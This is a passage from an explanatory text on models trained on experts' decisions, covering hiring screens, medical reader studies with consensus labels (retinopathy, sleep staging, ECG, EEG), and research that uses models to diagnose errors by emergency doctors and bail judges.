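| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The supervised model found far more people the company wanted to hire, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half. The exploring model had a slightly smaller gain in hiring and more than doubled that share. The researchers had not instructed it to increase diversity, but Black and Hispanic applicants were rarer in the training data, so they tended to receive slightly larger bonuses. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' level, and hiring success dropped only slightly.

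The hiring rates for the models are estimates, since many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated how those people would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar files. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't show. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing strict screeners with lenient ones. The applicants picked by strict screeners did no better in interviews, which suggests that the recruiters had little useful information beyond what was in the data.

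The researchers also trained a model of the recruiters, using only their decisions about whom to interview. This model is the closest equivalent in either study to the predicted judge. Among applicants who were interviewed, those it scored higher were no more likely to be hired, and if anything were slightly less likely. When it and the supervised model favoured different applicants, 5% to 8% of its choices were hired, compared with 17% to 20% of the supervised model's.

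In New York, a model of the judges outperformed them because their predictable habits were substantially related to risk. These recruiters' predictable habits seem to have been almost unrelated to who would be hired, at least among the applicants they let through, so applying those habits more consistently would not help. The supervised model succeeded because it learned from interview results.

Even the exploring model depended on the recruiters' past choices. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates when the recruiters had interviewed only five. With old records, it can learn only from those five, so it learns more slowly than it would in a live trial. Neither model showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months of the test, so the researchers ran a simulation in which Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily during 2018. The exploring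 model began choosing them much sooner than the supervised model did. The supervised model eventually caught up, but slowly, because it had been choosing so few Black applicants that it had little data on the improvement.

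## Medical reader studies: models trained on clinicians' consensus labels

Several doctors can examine the same photograph of an eye, so medical researchers can train models on the doctors' consensus labels. Researchers also use consensus labels to judge whether a model's or a doctor's answer is correct. Many claims that a model outperforms clinicians therefore mean only that the model agreed with a panel of clinicians more often than individual clinicians did.

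### How several opinions become one label

The simplest way to combine doctors' labels is a majority vote. If three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right in another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

Researchers can also average the opinions, so a 2–1 split becomes a label of 67% and 33%. Or they can ask two doctors and have a more senior one settle disagreements. The most expensive method is *adjudication*, in which doctors grade the cases separately and then discuss every disagreement until they accept one answer.

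In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared voting with adjudication for grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Graders give each photograph of the back of the eye one of five grades, from no disease to the most severe form. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs and adjudicated their disagreements. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs.

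The table shows how each grader performed against the adjudicated grades. *Sensitivity* is the share of photographs with moderate or worse disease that the grader caught. *Specificity* is the share of the other photographs that the grader correctly judged to be below moderate.

| Graders | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, one at a time | 74.4%, 74.6%, 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
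| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, one at a time | 74.9%, 75.2%, 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Voting helped both groups. If the ophthalmologists had missed disease independently of one another, the majority's sensitivity would have been 84.9%, based on their individual scores, which is very close to the actual 83.8%.

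The specialists' vote still missed 25 of the 210 photographs that they later agreed showed moderate or worse disease. A doctor who is the only one to notice something gets outvoted, but can point it out to the others in a discussion. When the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the adjudicated grade, the most common reason (36%) was that they had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artifacts. Dust on a camera can leave the same false lesion on many photographs, so it is a likely source of shared errors.

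During discussion, the specialists also found that the official definitions left some cases unclear, and they agreed on more precise ones. They said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. Some of the single doctors' "errors" therefore reflect differences in definition that nobody had explained to them.

Adjudication could also miss errors, because the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed. If all three missed the same lesion, the photograph was labeled healthy.

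### What a reader study measures

In a *reader study*, a model and a group of clinicians label the same cases, and researchers score both against a *reference standard*, the answers they have chosen to treat as correct.

The model gives each photograph a number between 0 and 1, and the result depends on the threshold above which a photograph counts as diseased. Krause and colleagues chose a low threshold, which suits screening. Their model caught 204 of the 210 diseased photographs, while the ophthalmologists' majority vote caught 176. But the model also raised 123 false alarms among about 1,600 other photographs, compared with 31 for the vote, so quoting sensitivity alone would make the model look far better than the doctors.

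To avoid this problem, researchers try every threshold and plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate. If a doctor's result lies below the curve, the model could have caught more disease at the same false alarm rate. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen photograph showing disease than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

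By this comparison, Krause and colleagues judged that their model performed about as well as individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists. They measured agreement with the adjudicated grades on the five-grade scale, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger differences more. The model scored 0.84 and the three ophthalmologists scored 0.80 to 0.84 individually, but the ophthalmologists' majority vote did better, at 0.87.

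### Photographs of the eye

That model succeeded one that Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained at Google and described in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016). For the earlier model, 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 photographs, giving each photograph three to seven grades. The researchers then tested the model on 9,963 photographs from American clinics, graded by eight ophthalmologists, and 1,748 from French hospitals, graded by seven. The model had to find eyes that needed a referral for moderate or worse retinopathy or for signs of swelling at the centre of the retina.

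At its more cautious threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on the American photographs. Its AUC was about 0.99 on both sets. The paper plots each ophthalmologist's performance next to the model's curve but does not call the model better. The reference standard was the majority vote of those same ophthalmologists, who often disagreed. All eight agreed on only 19.6% of the American photographs that the majority classed as needing referral.

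Gulshan and colleagues also varied the number of grades per photograph, and in their study consensus labels mattered more for testing the model than for training it. Adding grades to each training photograph brought no improvement, as one would expect if a network trained on about 100,000 photographs averages out the doctors' noise by itself, as the networks trained on corrupted labels did. The researchers then varied only the number of grades behind each label used to score the model, and its score rose steadily as they added grades. The model's answers had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from a less noisy answer key.

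Guan and colleagues, whose experiments with corrupted digits were described earlier, asked whether averaging doctors' opinions throws away useful information. Any two of their doctors gave a photograph the same grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph twice gave it the same grade 71% of the time. If one doctor grades every borderline case too severely, averaging that doctor's grades into the labels will give some photographs worse grades than others that look just like them. If the training data identify the doctor who gave each label, a network can learn that the severity is specific to that doctor.

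Guan and colleagues therefore trained a network with 31 outputs, one for each of 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the other doctors combined. For a new photograph, the network predicts the grade that each doctor and the combined group would give, even if they never saw it, and combines the predictions. They tested the network on 3,547 photographs with adjudicated grades, after removing from the training data every doctor who had graded any of them.

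| What the network learned to predict | Wrong grades on the test |
|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.8% |
| Each doctor separately, all counted equally | 21.9% |
| Each doctor separately, with a weight for each doctor | 20.6% |
| Each doctor separately, with weights that vary by photograph | 20.6% |

Using information about which doctor gave each grade removed about one error in seven. The method weighted each simulated doctor by how well it helped predict the grades that other doctors had given, so a doctor who alone noticed a subtle sign would get no extra weight for it. The experiment compared ways of training a network and did not test the network against doctors.

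### Recordings of sleep, hearts and brains

Sleep clinics record brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone overnight. A technician then labels each 30-second piece of the recording as wakefulness or one of four stages of sleep. In *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy*, Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 2,784 recordings, each labeled by one technician. They tested the combined networks on 70 recordings that six technicians had all labeled.

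In the study, the technicians' average accuracy was 81.3% when each technician's own vote counted towards the consensus, and 76.0% when each was scored against a consensus of the other five. The table uses the second method, which is fairer because technicians don't help set the labels they are scored against. It scores the model against the same five-person consensus as each technician.

| Technician left out of the consensus | Technician's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
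|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| 6 | 72.9% | 87.0% |

The model beat all six, a stronger result than beating their average. This isn't quite transcendence in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because the study doesn't compare the model with the best of the technicians who labelled its training data. The model also did worse on the lightest stage of sleep than it did overall, recognising only 46% of the pieces that the consensus assigned to that stage. Technicians often disagree on this brief stage as well.

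One of the most widely repeated claims of this kind comes from *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms* (2019). Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a network to recognise 12 classes of heart rhythm in 30-second recordings from a patch worn on the chest. The training set had 91,232 recordings, each labelled by one technician. For the test, nine cardiologists formed three committees of three. Each committee agreed on labels for a third of the 328 test recordings through discussion, and the six cardiologists outside the committee labelled the same recordings individually.

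The network's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.837, compared with 0.780 for the average cardiologist. The network did better on 11 of the 12 classes. The exception was ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, on which it scored 0.681 and the cardiologists 0.769.

The network was trained on labels from technicians, one per recording. Although technicians are less specialised than cardiologists, the network agreed with a committee of cardiologists more often than the average cardiologist did. The study did not give the technicians the same test, so it doesn't establish whether the network outperformed them.

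Reviewers have interpreted this result differently. *Revolutionizing electrocardiography*, a 2025 review, puts it under the heading "AI outperforms expert cardiologists" and describes the recordings as standard electrocardiograms, but they came from a single sensor, which gives cardiologists less information than the usual 12 leads. *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics*, another 2025 review, reports that a different model's F1 score of 0.863 exceeded cardiologists' 0.780. The cardiologists' score appears to come from Hannun and colleagues' study, where they read different recordings, so the comparison is not a reader study. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2026) more cautiously interprets the original figures as showing that the network matched cardiologists under study conditions.

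In *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) had 20 specialists, the largest expert panel in these studies, label ten-second segments of brain recordings as seizures, as one of four seizure-like patterns, or as something else. Each of the 35,740 test segments had labels from at least ten specialists. The researchers compared each expert's labels with the majority label of the other 19, and then the model's labels with the same majority.

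| Pattern | Average expert's sensitivity (range) | Experts below the model's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 52% (23–87%) | 45% |
| Periodic discharges on one side of the brain | 68% (36–91%) | 20% |
| Periodic discharges on both sides | 67% (25–93%) | 50% |
| Slow rhythmic waves on one side | 54% (25–81%) | 75% |
| Slow rhythmic waves on both sides | 61% (25–90%) | 55% |
| Anything else | 50% (5–90%) | 40% |

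The model performed about as well as an average expert. Even on its best pattern, a quarter of the experts did at least as well. Jing and colleagues set a low threshold for calling the model "noninferior". It had to beat more than 20% of the experts, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

On average, a specialist recognised only about half of the segments that most colleagues called seizures. If specialists disagree this much, the majority label may often be wrong too.

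### When the panel's answer counts as the truth

If a panel of doctors gets 10% of a set of yes-or-no cases wrong, a model that copies the panel perfectly will score 100% against the panel's answers, although its true accuracy is 90%. A more accurate doctor can score lower than the model. A doctor who is right on 95% of the cases, including every case the panel got wrong, will score 85%, because the study will count the panel's errors as the doctor's, along with the 5% of cases the doctor did get wrong.

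A short formula shows when this happens. Let u be a reader's true error rate, e the panel's error rate, and s the share of cases that both get wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the reader and the panel agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the reader's score against the panel is

1 − u − e + 2s

A reader's mistake is marked correct when the panel made the same mistake. If a model and a doctor are equally accurate but the model shares the panel's mistakes on an extra 2.5% of cases, the model will appear five percentage points more accurate.

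| Reader | True accuracy | Score against a panel that is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the panel | 90% | 100% |
| Doctor who is right whenever the panel is wrong | 95% | 85% |
| Doctor whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's | 95% | 86% |
| Model whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's | 90% | 82% |

The last two rows show that an imperfect panel can still rank readers correctly. If neither reader's mistakes are related to the panel's, s equals u × e, and the more accurate reader always scores higher as long as the panel is right more than half the time. The panel's errors then only shrink the measured gap, here from five points to four. The ranking can be wrong when the model has learned the panel's mistakes.

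This effect appeared when Krause and colleagues gave their network sharper photographs, which make tiny lesions easier to detect. The network's AUC for detecting any disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when scored against the adjudicated grades, but seemed to rise by only about one point when scored against the specialists' majority vote. When they voted, the specialists had missed many of the small lesions that they later found in discussion, so detecting those lesions did not raise the network's score and could even lower it.

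The studies differ in how well they protect against shared mistakes. Gulshan and colleagues took their test panels from ophthalmologists who had also helped label the training data, and recommended a further test against other experts. In the study of brain recordings, the same 20 specialists labelled both the training and test segments. Leaving out the expert being compared with the model was fair to that expert, but the model had still learned from the other 19.

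Hannun and colleagues were better protected against errors shared by the training and test labels, since technicians labelled the training data and cardiologists labelled the test data. Even so, the network tended to confuse the same pairs of rhythms as individual cardiologists did. Some of this confusion is unavoidable, because certain rhythms look alike in a short recording from one sensor. A committee of cardiologists could therefore make the same mistakes, and scoring the network against the committee's labels would not reveal them.

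The researchers re-examined 16 recordings that the network had called ventricular tachycardia and the committee had not. In seven of them, the committee had chosen a rhythm that differs from ventricular tachycardia only in being slower than 100 beats a minute, although the heart had beaten faster than that for part of the recording. Changing those seven labels raises the network's score on ventricular tachycardia from 0.68 to 0.82, above the cardiologists' 0.77. The committee's labels were clearly open to question, but the researchers describe re-examining only the network's errors. Doing the same for the cardiologists' errors might have removed some of those too.

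For sleep staging, the leads over individual technicians ranged from 4.6 to 17.5 points. The formula applies only roughly to a question with five possible answers, but shared mistakes could plausibly explain the smallest lead and are unlikely to explain the largest. However, all the technicians worked from similar rules. One rule assigns a piece of sleep to a deeper stage if slow waves fill 20% of it but not if they fill 18%. A model can learn to apply this cutoff more consistently than people do, and it will then agree better with a consensus, whether or not the cutoff matters for the patient's health.

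### Evidence from outside the panel

When a separate panel labels the test images, a model can't score well just by copying the personal habits of the people who labelled its training data. Both panels can still share mistakes that the whole profession makes, since their doctors learned from similar textbooks. To detect those mistakes, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone read the image.

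A better instrument can sometimes provide a more reliable label. Doctors who look for swelling at the centre of the retina in an ordinary photograph rely on nearby fatty deposits, which are only an indirect sign. Krause and colleagues recommend adding optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section and can detect the swelling itself.

A biopsy can show whether a suspicious lump is malignant, but doctors mostly order biopsies when they already suspect cancer, which creates the same selective labels problem as in the bail records. A study limited to patients who had biopsies can reveal false alarms but provides little information about cancers that no doctor suspected. Following all the patients for several years would reveal many of those cancers, but treatment during that time could change the outcomes.

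Stephansen and colleagues checked part of their work against a chemical test. Type 1 narcolepsy destroys the brain cells that produce hypocretin, so a low hypocretin level in the spinal fluid supports the diagnosis regardless of how a technician scores the patient's sleep. People with this disease often mix features of different sleep stages, for example by dreaming while half awake. A technician must choose one stage for each segment of the night, but the model gives a probability for every stage, and in these patients the probabilities were unusually mixed.

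The researchers trained a second program to recognise narcolepsy, mainly from these mixtures. In test data it identified 91% of the patients with type 1 narcolepsy and correctly ruled it out in 96% of the other people. In French and Chinese groups that had supplied no training data, the figures were 93% and 91%. Spinal fluid tests had confirmed the disease in 61 of the 63 French patients, while the Chinese diagnoses were based on symptoms. The second program learned from diagnoses, so the result doesn't come from imitating technicians alone. But it shows that the first model's probabilities contained medically useful information that would have been lost by keeping only its most probable answer.

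Most of the reader studies described here used recordings or photographs that clinics already had. In a *prospective* study, researchers plan the test before collecting the cases, so they can't choose cases to suit the model. *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation* (Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test a network on atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography* (Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same condition in existing recordings. Both studies concern diagnostic accuracy. Testing whether using a model improves patients' health would take a trial that randomly assigns some patients to doctors who use it. According to the 2026 review of cardiac electrophysiology, independent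 prospective tests of rhythm classifiers on diverse populations are still limited.

Researchers can also change what the model learns to predict. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on X-rays of arthritic knees to predict how much pain the patients reported, instead of the severity of the arthritis, which radiologists usually grade. Black patients in the study reported more pain than white patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

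The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the standard grades left out. Averaging more radiologists' grades would not have recovered those signs if the grading scale ignores them. A reader study that used the grades as its reference standard would have given the network a lower score for every knee in which it found damage that the scale doesn't count. Reported pain is an imperfect target, because it also depends on things outside the knee, and the result doesn't mean that the network reads X-rays better than radiologists for every purpose.

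## Predicting experts' decisions to find the causes of their errors

A model trained on experts' decisions copies the mistakes they share. This is a drawback if the model will replace the experts, but it also lets researchers identify the mistakes. They train one model to predict outcomes and another to predict the experts' decisions, then study the cases where the two disagree.

### How the comparison works

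Suppose a model trained on outcomes gives two emergency patients the same 5% chance of a heart attack. One has chest pain, and the other has no striking symptom but a long record of abnormal blood tests. If doctors order heart tests three times as often for patients like the first as for patients like the second, they seem to be giving chest pain too much weight or the blood tests too little.

Researchers can check thousands of patients at once with a regression, which fits a weighted sum to the decisions:

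decision = a · (predicted risk) + b · (feature) + residual

Suppose the feature is chest pain. If doctors decided only by risk and judged it accurately, chest pain would not help predict their decisions once the formula included the predicted risk, and b would be zero. A positive b suggests that doctors overweight chest pain, and a negative b suggests that they underweight it.

This regression is a small model of the doctors' decisions. Researchers need a larger model, such as a neural network, when nobody can list the relevant features in advance, as with photographs. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly used their model of judges' decisions to show that bail judges have the most trouble with high-risk defendants.

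When the two models disagree, the experts may still be right. They may have information that the models lack, and the model of outcomes may have learned only from cases the experts selected.

### Whom doctors test for a heart attack

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studies how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into those arteries and injects dye. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. Doctors can order a cheaper stress test first, but a patient with a positive result still needs catheterisation.

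The data cover 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of the two tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had a blockage opened or bypassed. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to such treatment. It used 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including the main symptom and two years of diagnoses and laboratory results. They kept a quarter of the patients out of training to check the predictions.

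Many tests had little chance of helping. The table shows what the hospital's tests cost for each year of life they were likely to save.

| Tested patients, by predicted risk | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $1,352,000 |
| Second-lowest fifth | $319,000 |
| Highest fifth | $46,000 |
| All tested patients | $90,000 |

A common limit for worthwhile care is $150,000 per year of life. The average test looks like good value, but 62% of the tests exceeded the limit. The recorded results show that doctors' private information doesn't justify these tests. The doctors had examined the patients and could use anything they noticed, yet only about 1% of the lowest-risk tenth went on to treatment, compared with 55% of the highest-risk tenth.

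### The patients they did not test

The model also predicted high risk for many patients whom doctors hadn't tested. Doctors tested only 38% of the group with the highest predicted risk. But nobody knows what the missing tests would have found, and the model's predictions of their results are unreliable. The patients kept out of training had 266 positive tests in total. If the model's predictions were right for the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have produced about ten times as many.

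Mullainathan and Obermeyer found one reason the model was too pessimistic. Doctors had seen patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, but the model's inputs didn't include them. When the researchers added the available ECGs, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all the highest-risk untested patients. So the part of the doctors' decisions that the first model couldn't explain reflected some real knowledge of patients' risk. A hospital that followed the first model alone would have tested many people whose ECGs were reassuring.

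The researchers therefore counted the deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart damage or blockages that doctors diagnosed late among untested patients in the 30 days after the visit. About 1.1% of eligible untested patients had one of these events, below the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. The rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk group, which made up 0.15% of untested patients, and 6.8% in the next group, which was about five times as large. The rates should have been low if doctors had left these patients untested because they knew them to be safe.

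The doctors had probably overlooked the danger, rather than recognised it and considered the patients too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded patients with recorded signs of such frailty. They then looked only at people who had not even received an ECG. Among the high-risk patients in this group, 4.3% had a serious event. Frailty would be a strange reason for withholding an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, and which doctors give to anyone they suspect of a heart problem.

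The study also used a natural experiment. Some shifts of emergency staff tested more patients than others, and which shift saw a patient depended mostly on when the patient arrived. On average, patients seen by high-testing shifts did no better. Among the riskiest fifth of patients, however, those seen by high-testing shifts had a death rate over the following year that was about 2.5 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third.

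That estimate is probably too large. By the paper's widest measure, the highest-testing shifts tested the riskiest patients 26.5 percentage points more often than the lowest-testing shifts did. With that difference, the estimate would mean that every 100 extra tests prevented nine or ten deaths, in a group where only about eight patients in 100 died within the year. The extra tests may have gone to unusually sick patients, but the staff who tested more may also have been more attentive in other ways. The direction of the result supports the claim of under-testing better than its size does.

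Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, leaving out the parts that need ECGs or shift times. They classed 53% of the tests given at these visits as wasteful. The number of patients whom doctors should have tested but didn't was at least 18% of the number they tested. Estimates of this percentage for the single hospital ranged from 16% to almost 100%, so the extent of under-testing is very uncertain.

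### Why paying doctors less to test would not fix it

Economists often attribute wasteful testing to how insurers pay for it. A doctor who is paid for each test will test some patients whose risk is too low to justify it. But if that doctor judges risk accurately, the riskiest patients will still get tested. If doctors test low-risk patients but also leave high-risk ones untested, that suggests they are ranking patients' risk wrongly.

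The differences between shifts support this. The table shows the share of patients tested by the shifts that tested least and most.

| Patients | Lowest-testing shifts | Highest-testing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted risk | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Highest predicted risk | 5.8% | 32.3% |

Staff who tested less cut useful tests by 82% and useless ones by 87%. Similarly, New York's stricter judges detained extra defendants from across the risk scale. A payment scheme that discouraged testing could therefore save money on low-risk patients while leaving more high-risk ones undiagnosed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that better choices would cut testing by 47%, and that 29% of the remaining tests would go to people whom doctors currently don't test.

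### Too few facts and too much chest pain

To find out why doctors ranked patients wrongly, the researchers built a series of formulas that predicted test results using more and more facts, from none to 1,500. The formula that best predicted the results used 224 facts, while the one that best matched the doctors' choices of whom to test used only 49. The extra information in the larger formula helped predict who had a blockage but not whom doctors would test.

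Among the 49 facts in the short formula, those more closely related to blockages tended to influence doctors more. The doctors seem to have used a short list of sensible signs reasonably well but neglected many weaker ones that add up. Three-quarters of the high-risk patients they left untested were among those whose risk the short formula underestimated most.

This appears to contradict the older research on judgment bootstrapping, in which very simple formulas outperformed experts. Much of the difference may come from the amount of data. Nobody can weigh 16,405 facts during an emergency visit, but Goldberg's psychologists had only eleven scores per patient, few enough for a person to consider, so they had little to overlook and a formula improved on their judgments mainly by being more consistent.

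In *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics*, Camerer (2017) suggests treating human judgment as machine learning done badly. Programmers limit how many details a model uses, because a model that fits every detail of its training data predicts new cases poorly. By this analogy, the emergency doctors used too few details. Camerer's own example shows a different fault, that extra information can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In an experiment that Oskamp published in 1965, psychologists and students answered questions about a man's personality as they read more of his life story. Their confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%.

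The comparison of 49 facts with 224 covers only what the hospital recorded in advance. Doctors also looked at the patient, asked questions and read the ECG. The result therefore shows only that they used little of the file, but their thinking about the patient may have been more complex.

Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms and, to a lesser extent, to demographic facts such as age and sex. At the same predicted risk, patients who reported chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients, compared with an overall testing rate of 2.9%. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

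Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider two explanations for this. One is that symptoms are *salient*, meaning that they attract attention. The other is that some symptoms are *representative* of a blockage, in the sense that they are much more common in people who have one. In this second account, a doctor who sees a patient with symptom M doesn't use the true probability of a blockage, P(B|M), but something like

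P(B|M) · g( P(M|B) / P(M|not B) )

where g is a function that grows with the ratio inside it. Suppose 40% of patients with a blockage report a certain symptom and 8% of other patients do. The ratio is 5, and the doctor inflates the risk accordingly. If 1% of all patients have a blockage, the true risk for someone with the symptom is still only about 5%.

The nine symptoms with a ratio above 1 accounted for nearly all of the extra testing. That favours the second explanation, although nine symptoms are not many to base it on. Patients with chest pain might also differ from others in ways the file doesn't record. Symptoms added nothing to the prediction of test results beyond the full predicted risk, but the researchers could check this only among patients whom doctors had tested. They describe this part of the work as exploratory.

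The study didn't compare the doctors with a model trained on their decisions. Its findings suggest that such a model would make testing more consistent, but would still send too many patients with chest pain for tests and would lose what the doctors learned from the ECG.

### Predicting a judge's ruling from a mugshot

The researchers in the heart attack study chose which explanations to test. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) wanted a method that could find influences nobody had thought of. They tried it on bail decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. After exclusions, the data covered 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020. Judges jailed the defendant in about 23% of cases.

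The researchers trained a network to predict these rulings using only the pixels of the defendant's mugshot. The judge may not look at that picture, but the police take it shortly before the hearing, so it shows roughly how the defendant looked in court. The table gives the AUC of predictions made from several sets of information. A perfect prediction would score 1.

| Information used to predict the ruling | AUC |
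|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| Strangers' ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness | 0.549 |
| Sex, age, race and skin tone | 0.571 |
| All of the above | 0.586 |
| Mugshot alone | 0.625 |
| Mugshot together with charge, criminal record, age and sex | 0.780 |

The mugshot alone improves on guessing by 0.125, which is 45% of the full model's improvement of 0.280. Another common measure is the share of variation in judges' rulings that a model explains. The full model explains only 11%, and the mugshot alone explains about 3%, or 27% of what the full model does.

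The effect on defendants is still large. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest mugshot scores 20 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was less than 5 points.

Psychologists already knew some of what the network had found, but sex, age, race, skin tone, the four rated traits and people's guesses about the rulings together explained only 22% of the variation in its predictions. Adding them all to the regression reduced the weight on the mugshot score only from 0.70 to 0.62. Strangers who tried to pick which of two defendants a judge had jailed were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

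### Could the face be a fair guide to risk?

A judge might be right to respond to a defendant's appearance, at least in the narrow sense of the law's aim, if it predicted new crimes. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether rearrest risk could explain judges' response to faces. A one-unit rise in the mugshot score was associated with a rise of 0.70 in the probability of jail, and a one-unit rise in predicted rearrest risk with a rise of 0.61. If judges responded to faces only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the mugshot score would have to correspond to a rise of 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, in the risk of rearrest. Among released defendants, the rise was only 0.61.

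The mugshot score predicted rearrest, but only about half as strongly as would justify the judges' response. Some of the link between the score and rearrest may come from police officers who also react to appearance. The calculation also leaves out jailed defendants. For the judges' response to be justified, the link between face and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among the people they jailed as among those they released. Ludwig and Mullainathan consider that implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake.

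The model that predicted New York judges' rulings had no photographs of defendants, so any effect of appearance that was unrelated to the case file was left in the residual, which the model discarded. Adding photographs would help such a model predict rulings but could well make its decisions worse, because it would then learn the judges' reactions to faces, including errors that most judges share.

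### Giving the features names

A score that predicts rulings doesn't show what in the face matters. To find out, programmers often use a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face, which was accurate but too broad to be useful.

The researchers instead altered computer-generated faces. They first trained a pair of networks on the mugshots. One generates faces and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce realistic pictures. The researchers then changed a generated face in small steps that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail while keeping the face realistic. In one example, the faces at the two ends of the sequence look like similar men, but the predicted chance is 13% for one and 41% for the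 other. Such pairs differ mainly in what affects the prediction, whereas photographs of two real defendants would also differ in many irrelevant ways.

The researchers paid people online to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail, told them the answer after each guess, and then asked them what differed between the faces. They did not interpret the pictures themselves because they might have seen what they expected to see. They first tested the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. People picked the older face 98% of the time, and 82% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

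With the jail predictions, 54 people began at little better than chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. To look for a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so it had to rely on something else. They used it to make new pairs, and a new group of people described one face as wider, rounder or heavier in about 22% of their comments. The researchers called this feature "heavy-faced".

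Other people, who knew nothing about the predictions, then rated real mugshots on both features. The table shows how their ratings related to judges' decisions in 9,604 cases that the network had not trained on.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in jailing, from the lowest to the highest quarter of ratings | 5.5 points | 7 points |
| Fall in jailing for each point on a nine-point scale | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
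| The same, after accounting for the other feature and all known factors | 1.0 point | 2.2 points |

Judges were more lenient towards people who looked tidy and people with fuller faces. The last row shows that the effect of fuller faces is much more robust. The grooming effect halves when the regression includes variables such as how competent a person looks, and what remains is weakly significant. Grooming may also have been measured poorly, because two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of just 0.14.

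The researchers had set aside another 19,009 cases and did not look at them until the journal had accepted the paper, so that they couldn't adjust their methods to fit. The main findings held up in those cases. However, all the cases come from one county, and the two new features and the known ones together explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so much of what the network uses in the faces is still unidentified.

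People who work with the courts were also unaware of the effect. When the researchers asked 15 staff from a public defender's office and a legal aid society why judges jail people, none mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. Their guesses from real mugshots were about as accurate as the network's, but they relied on largely different information, since combining the two predicted rulings about twice as well as either did alone.

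### Proxies, and the question of cause

These results do not prove that good grooming itself keeps defendants out of jail. Grooming could be a *proxy*, meaning that it predicts the ruling only because it goes along with the real cause, such as a drug problem or homelessness that the judge knows about. This is possible even if everyone recognises the feature in the pictures. The researchers also chose the label for the feature only after seeing the results.

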